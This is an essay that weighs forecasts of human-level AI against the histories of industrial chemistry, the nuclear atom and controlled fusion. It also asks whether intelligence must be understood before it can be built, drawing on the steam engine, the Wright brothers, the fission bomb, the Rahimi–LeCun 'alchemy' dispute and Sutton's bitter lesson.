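In 1856, 18-year-old William Perkin tried to make the malaria drug quinine from a chemical found in coal tar. He got a purple dye instead and was soon manufacturing it. Nobody yet knew that the molecules he was working with contained rings of six carbon atoms. August Kekulé proposed that ring for benzene in 1865, and it helped chemists design dyes instead of finding them by accident. By 1897 the German company BASF was selling synthetic indigo. Thomson discovered the electron that same year, so chemists had created a large industry by rearranging bonds before anyone knew what bonds consisted of.

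Fertiliser is perhaps a better example, because chemists knew what they wanted. Plants need nitrogen, but most cannot use the nitrogen in air. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that he could combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia. The reaction turns four molecules of gas into two and gives off heat, so high pressure and low temperature favour it, but at low temperature it is too slow. Haber needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. At BASF, Alwin Mittasch's team ran thousands of tests to find a cheap one and settled on iron with small amounts of other substances. Carl Bosch built the high-pressure equipment, and the company opened its first plant in 1913.

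Haber used nineteenth-century thermodynamics, which does not depend on a theory of what atoms are made of, to calculate how much ammonia he could expect at each temperature and pressure. He could not use it to predict which catalyst would work, and Mittasch's team found that by trial and error. Gerhard Ertl identified the steps of the reaction on the iron catalyst several decades later, and won a Nobel Prize in 2007 partly for that.

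In 1902 Wilhelm Ostwald patented a process for turning ammonia into nitric acid, which manufacturers use to make fertiliser and explosives. He did not believe in atoms at the time, and changed his mind only around 1908, after Perrin's results.

Theory was still useful to chemists. The structure of benzene and thermodynamics were both important, but they were partial theories at the level where chemists worked, and such theories were enough for much of what chemists did. Perkin made his dye more than half a century before anyone knew what an atom was.

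### Equations nobody could solve

Chemists in the 1930s mostly did not design substances from the theory of the nuclear atom, which suggests that the theory had not transformed practical chemistry. Wallace Carothers, for example, made nylon in 1935 with ordinary organic chemistry and the recent idea that plastics consist of very long molecules.

Paul Dirac had explained the main difficulty in 1929, when he wrote that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry but that applying them exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". Quantum mechanics describes the electrons in a molecule with a single function of all their positions, and each electron adds three coordinates. Recording that function at just ten points along each coordinate would take 1,000 numbers for the one electron in a hydrogen atom and 10³⁰ for the ten electrons in a water molecule.

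Dirac therefore called for approximate methods, and people spent the rest of the century developing them. Walter Kohn and John Pople shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for methods that chemists could by then run routinely on computers. These calculations needed faster machines as well as the right equations. About seventy years passed between learning the laws of chemistry and using them as an everyday tool.

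Practical results came sooner outside chemistry. The quantum theory of solids contributed to the transistor in 1947, only twenty years after Heitler and London's paper. A new theory may therefore do more at first for a neighbouring field than for the field that needed it.

### Lead into gold

Chemists could never have achieved their old goal of turning lead into gold without changing the atom's nucleus. In the American Chemical Society's *From Alchemy to Atoms*, the historian Larry Principe says that nobody ever proved that lead could not become gold. Chemists stopped talking about it in the early eighteenth century mainly to look respectable, and many leading ones kept trying in private.

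The nuclear atom explained why every attempt to turn lead into gold by chemistry had failed. A lead nucleus has a charge of 82 and a gold nucleus 79, so lead must lose three protons to become gold. Removing a proton from a heavy nucleus takes millions of electronvolts, while chemical reactions only rearrange the outer electrons and involve a few electronvolts per atom. No improvement in furnaces or acids would have closed that gap, which is why Dreyfus's comparison of AI with alchemy has some force.

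Rutherford reported the first artificial transmutation in 1919. He had fired alpha particles into nitrogen and seen flashes on a screen too far away for the alpha particles to reach. The flashes came from hydrogen nuclei, or protons. A nitrogen nucleus has a charge of 7 and an alpha particle has a charge of 2, so when the nucleus absorbs the particle and throws out a proton, it is left with a charge of 8, which makes it oxygen. The reaction is so rare that Patrick Blackett later recorded it only eight times in about 23,000 photographs of alpha particles passing through nitrogen.

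Physicists made radioactive gold from mercury in 1941, and in 1980 Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues announced that they had made a tiny amount of gold from bismuth. In 2025 CERN announced that its Large Hadron Collider had turned lead into gold. The collider sends lead nuclei past each other at almost the speed of light, and when two of them narrowly miss, the electric field of one can knock protons out of the other. A lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold.

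CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reports that the collider produced a total of about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, or 29 picograms. Production peaks at about 89,000 nuclei a second at one of the collision points. At that rate, making a gram would take about a billion years.

Nobody has seen any of this gold. The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV*, used data from 2018 to count how often lead nuclei emitted three protons and at least one neutron, and inferred the amount of gold from that count, with an uncertainty of about a third. Most of the gold nuclei would be unstable, and they hit the collider's equipment and break up almost at once.

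So the alchemists' dream came true in a form that would have been no use to them, and transmutation has hardly become a more practical way to get gold since. Turning uranium into plutonium was far more important. By 1945 reactors were doing this by the kilogram, 26 years after Rutherford turned nitrogen into oxygen and only 12 after he dismissed hopes of atomic power. This is the best example in this history of a practical capability arriving suddenly, though it came from nuclear physics, and the people who achieved it were not trying to solve a problem in chemistry.

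### If AI resembled chemistry

A theory of intelligence might arrive as the nuclear atom did, within a few years and largely unnoticed at first. If chemistry is a guide, people would already have built many capable machines by then. The theory would explain why those machines worked, show which kinds were missing, and perhaps reveal that some popular earlier theory was wrong. It would not necessarily make the next machine much better, because the calculations it required might be as hopeless as Dirac's. Its arrival may therefore be a poor sign of how close human-level machine intelligence is.

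Perkin, Haber and Ostwald all succeeded without the nuclear model of the atom, which weakens the claim that nobody will build human-level machine intelligence without an account of intelligence. Their example does not make a short timeline much more likely, because the chemical industry took more than half a century to get from Perkin's mauve to Haber's ammonia. If AI resembles industrial chemistry, the speed at which machines are improving should be a better guide for forecasters than how much anyone understands about minds.

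The claim does hold for gold, so much depends on whether human-level machine intelligence is more like gold or ammonia. One reason to think it is more like ammonia is that nature produces both ammonia and human intelligence without any special physics. Soil bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia, and brains are made of ordinary cells. Nobody had ever seen lead turn into gold by ordinary chemical means. This suggests that AI researchers are not blocked by a level of nature their tools can't reach, though it doesn't show that today's methods are the right ones.

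Partial successes are another clue. Dye makers produced real dyes from the start and then better ones, whereas centuries of alchemy produced no gold. But alchemists often thought they were making progress. Principe still demonstrates a recipe from Roman Egypt that makes a silver coin look convincingly like gold after about eight minutes in a solution of lime and sulphur. The colour comes from a thin layer of silver sulphide. A goldsmith could expose the coin by weighing or scratching it, but AI researchers have no equally easy test of whether apparent progress is real. Mitchell complained that people had mistaken reading-comprehension scores for actual comprehension.

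## What controlled fusion shows about long research efforts

Controlled fusion is the opposite case from chemistry, because the theory came first and there is still no power station. Fusion research is about as old as AI and just as well known for missing its predicted dates, but it has a numerical measure of progress, which AI mostly lacks.

### "Thirty years away"

The old joke is that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* looked for the first person to say it but couldn't find them. The earliest printed example in Barry Popik's collection, *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, is from *Business Week* in 1990. The physicist Robert Park told the magazine that people had been saying this for years, but that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away.

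The forecasts behind the joke are older. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who was chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. OODA Loop describes a chart published in 1971 by the American physicist Richard Post that showed fusion widely available on a commercial scale by 1990, though he hedged. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, gave no date. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, quotes him as saying in 1972 that fusion would be ready "when society needs it".

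A veteran of sixty years in the field gave a more exact version of the joke in Physics Today. When the research was ten years old, the reactor was ten years away. When it was twenty years old, the reactor was twenty years away, and so on. This was meant as a complaint, but the same forecasts follow from Laplace's rule. After n years of failure, the rule gives even odds of success within the next n + 1 years, so somebody who knew only the age of the field could reasonably keep giving that age as the likely wait.

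Bhabha and Post based their dates for fusion on what they expected researchers to do, so the missed dates count against those expectations. The joke about fusion being thirty years away is weaker evidence. According to the same veteran, people used to say that about electric rocket propulsion too, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it.

### What a fusion plasma has to do

The easiest reaction to use joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million. The hydrogen nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot for them to collide fast enough to fuse. At such temperatures atoms separate into a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, which cools if it touches a wall.

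There are two main ways around this. In magnetic confinement, a magnetic field keeps the charged particles away from the walls, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. In inertial confinement, lasers crush a small capsule of fuel so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart.

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a machine must hold its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through his reasoning and extend it. Suppose a cubic metre of plasma contains n nuclei, half of each kind, at temperature T. The neutrons escape, so only the helium nuclei heat the plasma. They do so at a rate of n²Rε/4, where ε is the 3.5 million electronvolts and R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. The plasma contains 3nT of heat. If τ is the confinement time, meaning how long it would take to lose that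 much heat, it loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. Leaving out the energy that escapes as radiation, the plasma can keep itself hot when

n²Rε/4 ≥ 3nT/τ, or nTτ ≥ 12T²/(Rε).

The left side of the second version is the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time. Between about 10 and 20 thousand electronvolts (keV), R grows roughly as T², so the right side hardly changes and one number can serve as the target. With radiation included, Wurzel and Hsu put the minimum for ignition at 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees. A plasma that has ignited needs no more outside heating. Releasing as much fusion energy as the plasma absorbs takes only about a sixth of that triple product.

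The triple product has limits as a measure. A machine can make up for low density with longer confinement, but not for the wrong temperature, because cold fuel hardly fuses. Uneven or impure plasmas also need a higher triple product than this ideal figure.

### Twenty-six years of doubling

In 1968 Soviet physicists announced that a tokamak in Moscow, T-3, had produced a much hotter plasma than rival designs. Many Western researchers doubted the claim until a British team took a laser to Moscow the next year and measured the temperature. The table lists some of the record-setting tokamaks from T-3 onward, using data from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

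| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Share of the ideal ignition figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0007% |
| TFR | 1974 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.04% |
| Alcator A | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.8% |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4% |
| JET | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 21% |
| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 27% |

The triple product rose by a factor of about 40,000 in 26 years. It doubled just over 15 times, or about once every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the two-year doubling of transistors on a computer chip. Over the same period, fusion supplied no electricity. Anyone who judged the field by whether it had reached its goal would have seen 26 years of failure, even though its researchers were making some of the fastest sustained progress in any technology.

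The same numbers show how Hanson's way of forecasting can go wrong. In 1978 a fusion expert could truthfully have said that the field had come 0.8 per cent of the way in nine years. At that average rate the rest would have taken more than a thousand years, but seventeen years later the field had come more than a quarter of the way.

Extending the doubling would have misled people just as badly. In 1995, doing so would have put the ideal ignition figure at about 1998. More than thirty years later, no tokamak has beaten TFTR's triple product. Heat escapes more slowly from a bigger plasma, so the obvious next step was a much larger machine, which governments took decades to agree on and build. Even a real, steady trend can end when the next step costs several billion dollars.

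TFTR's record was also less impressive than it looks, because its plasma was at 43 keV, about three times the ideal temperature. The ratio of fusion power to heating power was only 0.16. In 1997 JET, a European tokamak in England, did much better with a lower triple product, producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a ratio of about 0.63. JET later released more energy in longer runs, including 69 megajoules in one run in 2023, but at a ratio of only 0.37. Those later experiments were designed to prepare for the next machine rather than to break the 1997 record.

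### One shot, four gains

Laser fusion was the first approach to pass a ratio of 1. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, according to OKDiario. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) says this had been the goal since 2009. The laboratory had hoped to reach it by 2012.

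NIF's progress was abrupt, unlike the smooth rise of the tokamaks. Its best ratio was 0.03 in 2017 and 0.09 in February 2021, then 0.69 that August. Near ignition, the helium nuclei heat the surrounding fuel, which makes it fuse faster and produce more helium, so a slightly better capsule or laser pulse can greatly increase the energy output. Someone who knew only NIF's energy output would have had little warning of the jump, but its physicists could see the temperature and pressure approaching the threshold.

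On 7 April 2025, NIF set a record by producing 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy (LLNL, 2026). The record still stood in late 2026, according to the Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). The report describes a new capsule in which the amount of tungsten in the shell rises and falls gradually instead of abruptly. This apparently keeps the shell from mixing with the fuel, and shots with the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design.

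Headlines call these results "energy gain", but researchers use the word for at least four different ratios.

| Kind of gain | What it compares | NIF's record shot |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Fusion energy with the energy the fuel absorbs | About 460 |
| Scientific gain, or target gain | Fusion energy with the laser light or other heating that enters the machine | 4.13 |
| Wall-plug gain | Fusion energy with the electricity the machine uses | About 0.03 |
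| Engineering gain | Electricity sent to the grid with electricity fed back to run the machine | None, as NIF has no generator |

The first figure assumes that the fuel absorbed 0.9 per cent of the laser energy, which Wurzel and Hsu give as typical of NIF's method. The third assumes that the laser drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, as was widely reported for the 2022 shot. The same experiment can therefore look like a huge success or a 97 per cent energy loss, depending on which energy input is counted.

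A power station needs engineering gain. If it turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, and a fraction e of the electricity fed back reaches the target as laser light or other heating, then

engineering gain = 0.4 × e × (scientific gain + 1) − 1.

A future laser might have an efficiency, e, of 0.1. The station would then need a scientific gain of 24 to power itself, and NIF's gain of 4.13 would supply about a fifth of the electricity the station used. With a laser as inefficient as NIF's, the break-even gain would be about 360. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical laser plant would need a gain of about 100, and a magnetic one about 20, because magnetic machines waste much less energy on heating. LLNL plans to raise NIF's laser energy to 2.6 megajoules, which could allow yields above 30 megajoules, a gain of about 12. The upgrade is for nuclear weapons research and was not designed to close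 the rest of the gap.

### Dates that move

The largest magnetic fusion project is ITER, a tokamak that 35 countries are building in southern France. It should produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power it takes in, though it won't generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* says the project originally planned to run on deuterium and tritium in 2026. The table shows how that date has moved since.

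| Schedule | Start of operation | Deuterium–tritium operation | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

The 2016 dates come from Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) and the 2024 dates from slides by ITER's Alain Becoulet. He blames late deliveries, poor quality, the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans", none of which is a problem with the physics of fusion. The start dates are not quite comparable, since the earlier ones were for a brief low-power test. According to Nuclear Engineering International, ITER dropped that test because it would have meant running a machine with known defects.

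The latest schedule is holding so far. ITER reported in November 2025 that it was somewhat ahead of plan and below its planned costs. By July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), workers had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor's core, with the sixth installed almost six months early. Europe finished its last section of the vacuum vessel that autumn.

Private companies promise earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) give 2027 as the date for SPARC's results and note that this date, too, has slipped. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Pacific Fusion told POWER that it had a credible chance of high-gain fusion "this decade". It broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico in August 2026 (NNSA, 2026).

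There are good reasons to be cautious about fusion companies' claims. *Forever 20 years away* (Brooks, 2014) reported Lockheed Martin's promise to build, within ten years, a reactor that could power a city and fit on the back of a truck. Those ten years passed without one. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company Fuse claimed the highest yield of any private fusion firm, 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in a single shot. Even if every neutron came from deuterium and tritium, that is less than four joules, about two million times less than NIF's record. *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (MindLounge, 2026) reports that in October General Fusion announced a "world first" for heating its plasma past 1 keV. The electrons in T-3 had been that hot in 1969, although T-3 used a different method.

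### Was it the money?

Many fusion researchers say the forecasts always depended on funding. In 1976 the American government's energy research agency published a plan that tied the date of a demonstration reactor to the level of spending. With the greatest useful effort, a reactor could run by about 1990. A moderate programme would take until about 2005. At roughly the spending of the time, the planners did not expect ever to build one.

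Spending rose for a few years after the oil crisis and then fell, eventually to well below the level described in the plan as never enough. In 1980 Congress passed an act calling for a demonstration plant around the end of the century but did not provide the money. Robert Conn, a fusion engineer, concedes in *Reflections on Fusion's History* that early progress was slower than expected, but argues that researchers have mostly not controlled their own destiny.

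This is a good reply to the joke. If a builder says a house will take two years and the client stops paying after the foundations are laid, the delay doesn't show that the estimate was bad. The reply also fits Davidson's suggestion that forecasters should count effort instead of years. If fusion got a third of the planned effort, thirty years of failure are about as much evidence as ten years of failure under the planned programme would have been.

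The plan is much weaker as evidence that money would have produced fusion power by 1990. Nobody tested it, and it could not have allowed for what experimenters learned in the early 1980s, that heating a plasma harder made it lose heat faster. In 1982 a German team accidentally discovered a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled the confinement time. ITER did get a great deal of money, but it is still well over a decade late, and TechSpot reports that its cost has grown from about $5 billion to more than $22 billion. More money in the 1970s would probably have brought fusion closer, but it's hard to say by how much.

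### Is human-level AI at least as far off?

Some people have used fusion to argue that AGI must be a long way off. Fusion researchers know the physical laws and, in some detail, what a reactor must do. Most of their effort goes into one leading design, and governments are paying for it. Even so, they are at least fifteen years from a commercial plant. AI researchers have no comparable laws of intelligence and no design that everyone expects to work. By this argument, AGI should take at least as long as fusion, and probably longer.

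Critics have disputed almost every part of this argument. Some say the agreement about fusion is overstated, since many experts doubt that tokamaks will ever produce affordable electricity. Others say that government support is poor evidence about a technology because it shows what politicians believe. Comparing the cost of ITER with that of training one AI model is also misleading, because the fair comparison is with everything AI developers spend on computers.

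Another objection is that planned technologies often go unbuilt, while unplanned ones appear. In the 1940s German engineers designed a railway with a gauge of three metres, about twice the usual width. It needed no new science, but nobody built it. Smartphones did arrive, though nobody in the 1940s had a plan for them.

A more interesting reply is that fusion was easy to produce but is hard to control. The United States set off a large fusion explosion in 1952, only a few years after serious work began. The difficult part is keeping the reaction small and steady enough to run a power station. If AGI is more like the bomb, in that it only has to work once and needs no delicate balance to keep going, the seventy years of work on reactors are the wrong comparison. However, fusion happens naturally in every star, while nobody has found intelligence beyond Earth, which might mean that intelligence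 is harder to produce.

I think that last point matters less than how the two natural examples differ. The sun is a poor model for a reactor. Its core is only about a tenth as hot as ITER's plasma will be, and a cubic metre of it gives off roughly 300 watts, less than the same volume of human bodies. The sun shines brightly because it is enormous. Engineers therefore have to get far more power from each cubic metre than the sun does. A brain, by contrast, already has the ability that AI researchers want, is a convenient size, and runs on about 20 watts.

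Lawson's theory gave fusion researchers a precise statement of how hard their problem was. AI researchers have no such statement, so their problem could be harder than fusion or much easier. The weakest step in the argument is therefore its assumption that a missing theory can only lengthen the wait.

### Where the two fields differ

Even the contrast between fusion, which has a theory, and AI, which lacks one, is less sharp than it looks. Physicists know the laws that govern each particle in a plasma, but they could not use those laws to predict how turbulence would carry heat out of a tokamak, so they had to build machines and measure it. AI researchers likewise know exactly what arithmetic each part of a neural network does, but still cannot predict what the whole network will be able to do. The real difference between the fields is that only fusion researchers can state their target in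 physical units.

That makes the remaining distance much easier to measure in fusion than in AI, at least for the physics. Nobody knows what test score would mean that an AI system could do nearly all of a person's cognitive work. But the triple product covers only part of the distance to a power station, and the field has only a rough idea of the rest. Wurzel and Hsu stress that cost, materials, maintenance and public acceptance matter just as much. A plant must also make its own tritium, because tritium barely exists in nature and half of any supply decays in about twelve years.

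The expense and slowness of experiments probably explain more of fusion's slow pace than theory does. In MeteoWeb's *Raggi gamma ed elettroni da laser* (2026), a researcher at ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, says each test at NIF costs about a million dollars. NIF had achieved ignition only ten times by October 2025, almost three years after the first success. Researchers can't find out how a large burning plasma behaves in a tokamak until they have a machine like ITER, which will have taken 24 years from the start of construction to its first research. An idea about neural networks can often be tested on a small one in an afternoon, and the result can teach researchers something about large ones. This advantage is shrinking, because the largest AI systems now take months and a great deal of money to train. If each further step required an experiment as slow and expensive as ITER, AI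 progress could stall as the triple product did after 1995.

Partial success is also worth more in AI than in fusion. A reactor that produces 90 per cent of the electricity it uses is worthless as a power station, so fusion has depended on governments, weapons programmes and patient investors. A program with only some of a person's abilities can be worth a lot of money. R1 was saving its owner millions of dollars a year in the 1980s, and today's AI companies pay for part of their research by selling the results of earlier research. Slow progress in fusion gave governments a reason to cut its budget, which slowed it further. Governments have cut AI funding too, for instance after Lighthill's report, but a field with paying customers is less exposed to such cuts.

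For these reasons fusion is a poor guide to how many years AI will take. It is more useful for judging the argument that starts from the lack of an account of intelligence. Fusion researchers had an account of fusion in the 1950s, but seventy years later they still have no power station, because the machine it required was extremely hard to build. AI could face a similar delay if an account of intelligence turned out to require, say, a detailed copy of every connection in a brain. If the account instead described something that would run on computers people already own, the wait after its discovery might be very short.

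## Whether intelligence must be understood before it can be built

AI developers are in nearly the opposite position from fusion researchers. They have machines that can do a great deal, but no theory that explains why. Whether they can continue without one depends on what they would need to understand, and "understanding intelligence" can mean at least three things.

Understanding intelligence can mean knowing how brains work, which Allen and Greaves thought would be necessary. It can also mean knowing what intelligence is, in brains or machines, well enough to tell from a design whether the result will be intelligent. Deutsch thought such a theory was missing. Or it can mean knowing how to run a process that produces intelligence. Evolution is one such process, and it produced people without anyone understanding anything, so strictly speaking no understanding is necessary. But evolution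 took billions of years, and developers want something faster.

Developers create language models by training them. They start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, which are random at first, and feed it text. The network gives a probability to every possible next word. Software then works out whether raising or lowering each number would have made the word that actually came next more probable, and adjusts the number slightly in that direction. After trillions of words, the network can write essays and computer programs. Training a network well takes expertise in networks, data and chips, but nobody has to choose the final numbers or know what they mean.

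### Engines, wings and bombs

Thomas Newcomen and James Watt developed the steam engine without a theory of how heat turns into work. Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled the steam with water. This left a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the outside air drove the piston down. Experimenters in the previous century had shown that air presses hard enough to do this, though it is unclear how much of their work Newcomen knew. In 1765 Watt realised that such engines wasted most of their steam reheating a cylinder that the water had just cooled, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel.

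Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of one in 1824. In its later form, the theory says that an engine taking in heat at temperature T₁ and giving it off at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most

1 − T₂/T₁

of the heat into work. With steam at 373 degrees (the boiling point of water) and a condenser at 313, the limit is 16 per cent. Watt's engines managed perhaps 3. Engineers had already found that hotter, high-pressure steam saved coal, and the theory explained why. Rudolf Diesel later used it to design a new kind of engine, which in 1897 turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's energy into work.

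Wilbur and Orville Wright relied much more on measurement. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced far less lift than they had calculated from the standard formula,

lift = k × wing area × speed² × a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle.

With lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour, most engineers took k in the lift equation to be 0.005. The Wrights' own tests gave about 0.0033, so the old figure made predictions of lift about 50 per cent too high. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wings, using balances made from bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades. The resulting table of coefficients was good enough for them to design the 1902 glider, which flew much as they expected, and the powered machine of 1903.

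No theory available to the Wrights could have predicted those coefficients. The usual mathematics of a frictionless fluid implied that a body moving steadily through air would have no drag. Between 1902 and 1906, Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia worked out how a wing's shape produces lift. The Wrights did without this theory because they needed to know only how much lift each wing would give, not why.

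The fission bomb needed its theory first. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a lump of natural uranium will not explode however large it is. Even pure uranium-235 will not explode below a critical mass, because too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, but their estimate still gave the British government a reason to take the bomb seriously and showed what it would have to make. No inventor would have separated that much of a rare isotope without a theory predicting that it would explode. By 1945 American physicists trusted their calculations enough to use the uranium design on Hiroshima without first testing it in a full explosion.

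The main difference between these cases is whether a bad version works a little. An engine that wastes 99 per cent of its heat can still pump water out of a mine, and a poor wing still gives some lift. Chemists looking for a catalyst for Haber's ammonia process could compare each yield with the last. But an inventor without the theory would have learned nothing useful from half a critical mass.

Training works by small adjustments that each make the output slightly less wrong, so it depends on problems where partial solutions partly work. The success of language models suggests that a surprising amount of what people do can be learned this way. Some abilities might still appear only once several parts are all in place, and training would have trouble finding those.

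### The alchemy dispute

Machine-learning researchers argued about this in December 2017. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won an award for an old paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly. Dreyfus had made the same comparison about a field he thought could not reach its goal, whereas Rahimi was criticizing one that was succeeding. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that they had used the word to describe a method that gets practical results, not as an insult.

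Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had helped to develop neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples were the telescope and optics, the steam engine and thermodynamics, the aeroplane and aerodynamics, radio and information theory, and the computer and computer science. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and only take up a complicated one when it starts to matter in practice. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, because nobody could prove that training them would reach a good solution.

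LeCun's list depends on which theory he pairs with each device. Radio came before information theory, but Heinrich Hertz looked for radio waves in the 1880s because James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied that they existed. Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, about a decade before anyone had an electronic one. Most of these devices drew on some theory and then inspired more. This history counts against the claim that a full theory has to come first, but it doesn't show that builders can do without theory.

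In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what people like LeCun had learned from building many networks. They seem to have disagreed mainly about tone and priorities, since both wanted more understanding and neither said that progress had to stop until they had it.

A news report quoted by Bownds (2018) gives one reason why theory had fallen behind. Csaba Szepesvári, a computer scientist at DeepMind, said that researchers found it easier to publish a paper that beat a benchmark than one that helped explain how a program worked. If he was right, theory is lacking partly because the field rewarded other work, so the lack is weaker evidence that the theory is hard to find.

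### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and reward, made a stronger claim than LeCun. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers hold AI back when they build in their own ideas about how thinking works. In his view, these ideas help at first, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, which are general methods that can use much more computation.

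He gave four examples. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, methods that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more calculation. In vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes once deep learning did better.

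Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper. With a fixed amount of computing power, a researcher can improve a program only by adding knowledge. A few years later much more computing power is available, and the added knowledge often gets in the way. Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are too complicated for anyone to write down, so people should build only the methods that discover them. If he is right, builders don't need an account of how people think, and looking for one takes time away from what works.

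Sutton's evidence is less general than his conclusion. He chose four problems on which search and learning won and left out those on which they hadn't. He also gives no date for "the long run", so he can answer any successful hand-built system by asking people to wait. His essay doesn't answer DeLong's (2025) questions in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* about where the range of problems suited to these methods ends and what tools people will need beyond it.

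Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that people still supplied the ingenuity, only in a different place. His best example is the networks that label images. Their designers knew that objects move around, so they made the networks apply the same small filters all over a picture, which lets them recognise a cat wherever it sits. People also choose the network's overall design and prepare the training data. Brooks thought some networks needed even more built-in knowledge. One mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, an error no person would make, because stop signs are red. He wanted researchers to build in colour constancy, the ability to see a colour as the same in different light.

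Brooks is right that people put a lot of thought into these systems. Some of it came from neuroscience, as studies of the visual system helped inspire the image networks. But most of the ingenuity he describes is know-how about training, and developers can get more of that by experiment, much as the Wrights got their table. His point therefore does little to show that developers need an account of intelligence.

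The linguist Noam Chomsky objected to the idea of success without understanding. According to *Scientific American*'s report on a symposium at MIT, he said that statistical language programs approximated data without analysing it, and that he knew of nothing like this notion of success in the history of science. His complaint is fair if the aim is to explain language, but a program that translates well is a successful translator even if linguists learn nothing from it.

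### Maps of brains

Neuroscientists have got much better at mapping brains since Allen and Greaves wrote in 2011. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, announced a connectome, or complete wiring map, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and other partners. A Russian news report, *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026), gives more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million connections, perhaps because of a different counting method. The team cut the nervous system into very thin slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used AI to join the images, and people checked the result. Researchers can now follow a signal's route from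 a light-sensing cell in the eye to a neuron that controls movement.

Such maps can explain particular behaviours. The review article *Connectomes* describes how researchers noticed eight neurons that connect to the pair of large nerve fibres in the fly's escape circuit. They predicted from the wiring that these neurons would affect the circuit, and activating them with light did make the large fibres easier to excite.

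A map of a brain's connections can leave out much of what is needed to simulate it, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. A forum post, *Whole Brain Emulation*, says that scientists have known how the worm's 302 neurons connect since at least 1986. In 2011 Dalrymple, a researcher working on a simulation of the worm's brain, expected to be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that it was still open that year, largely for lack of data.

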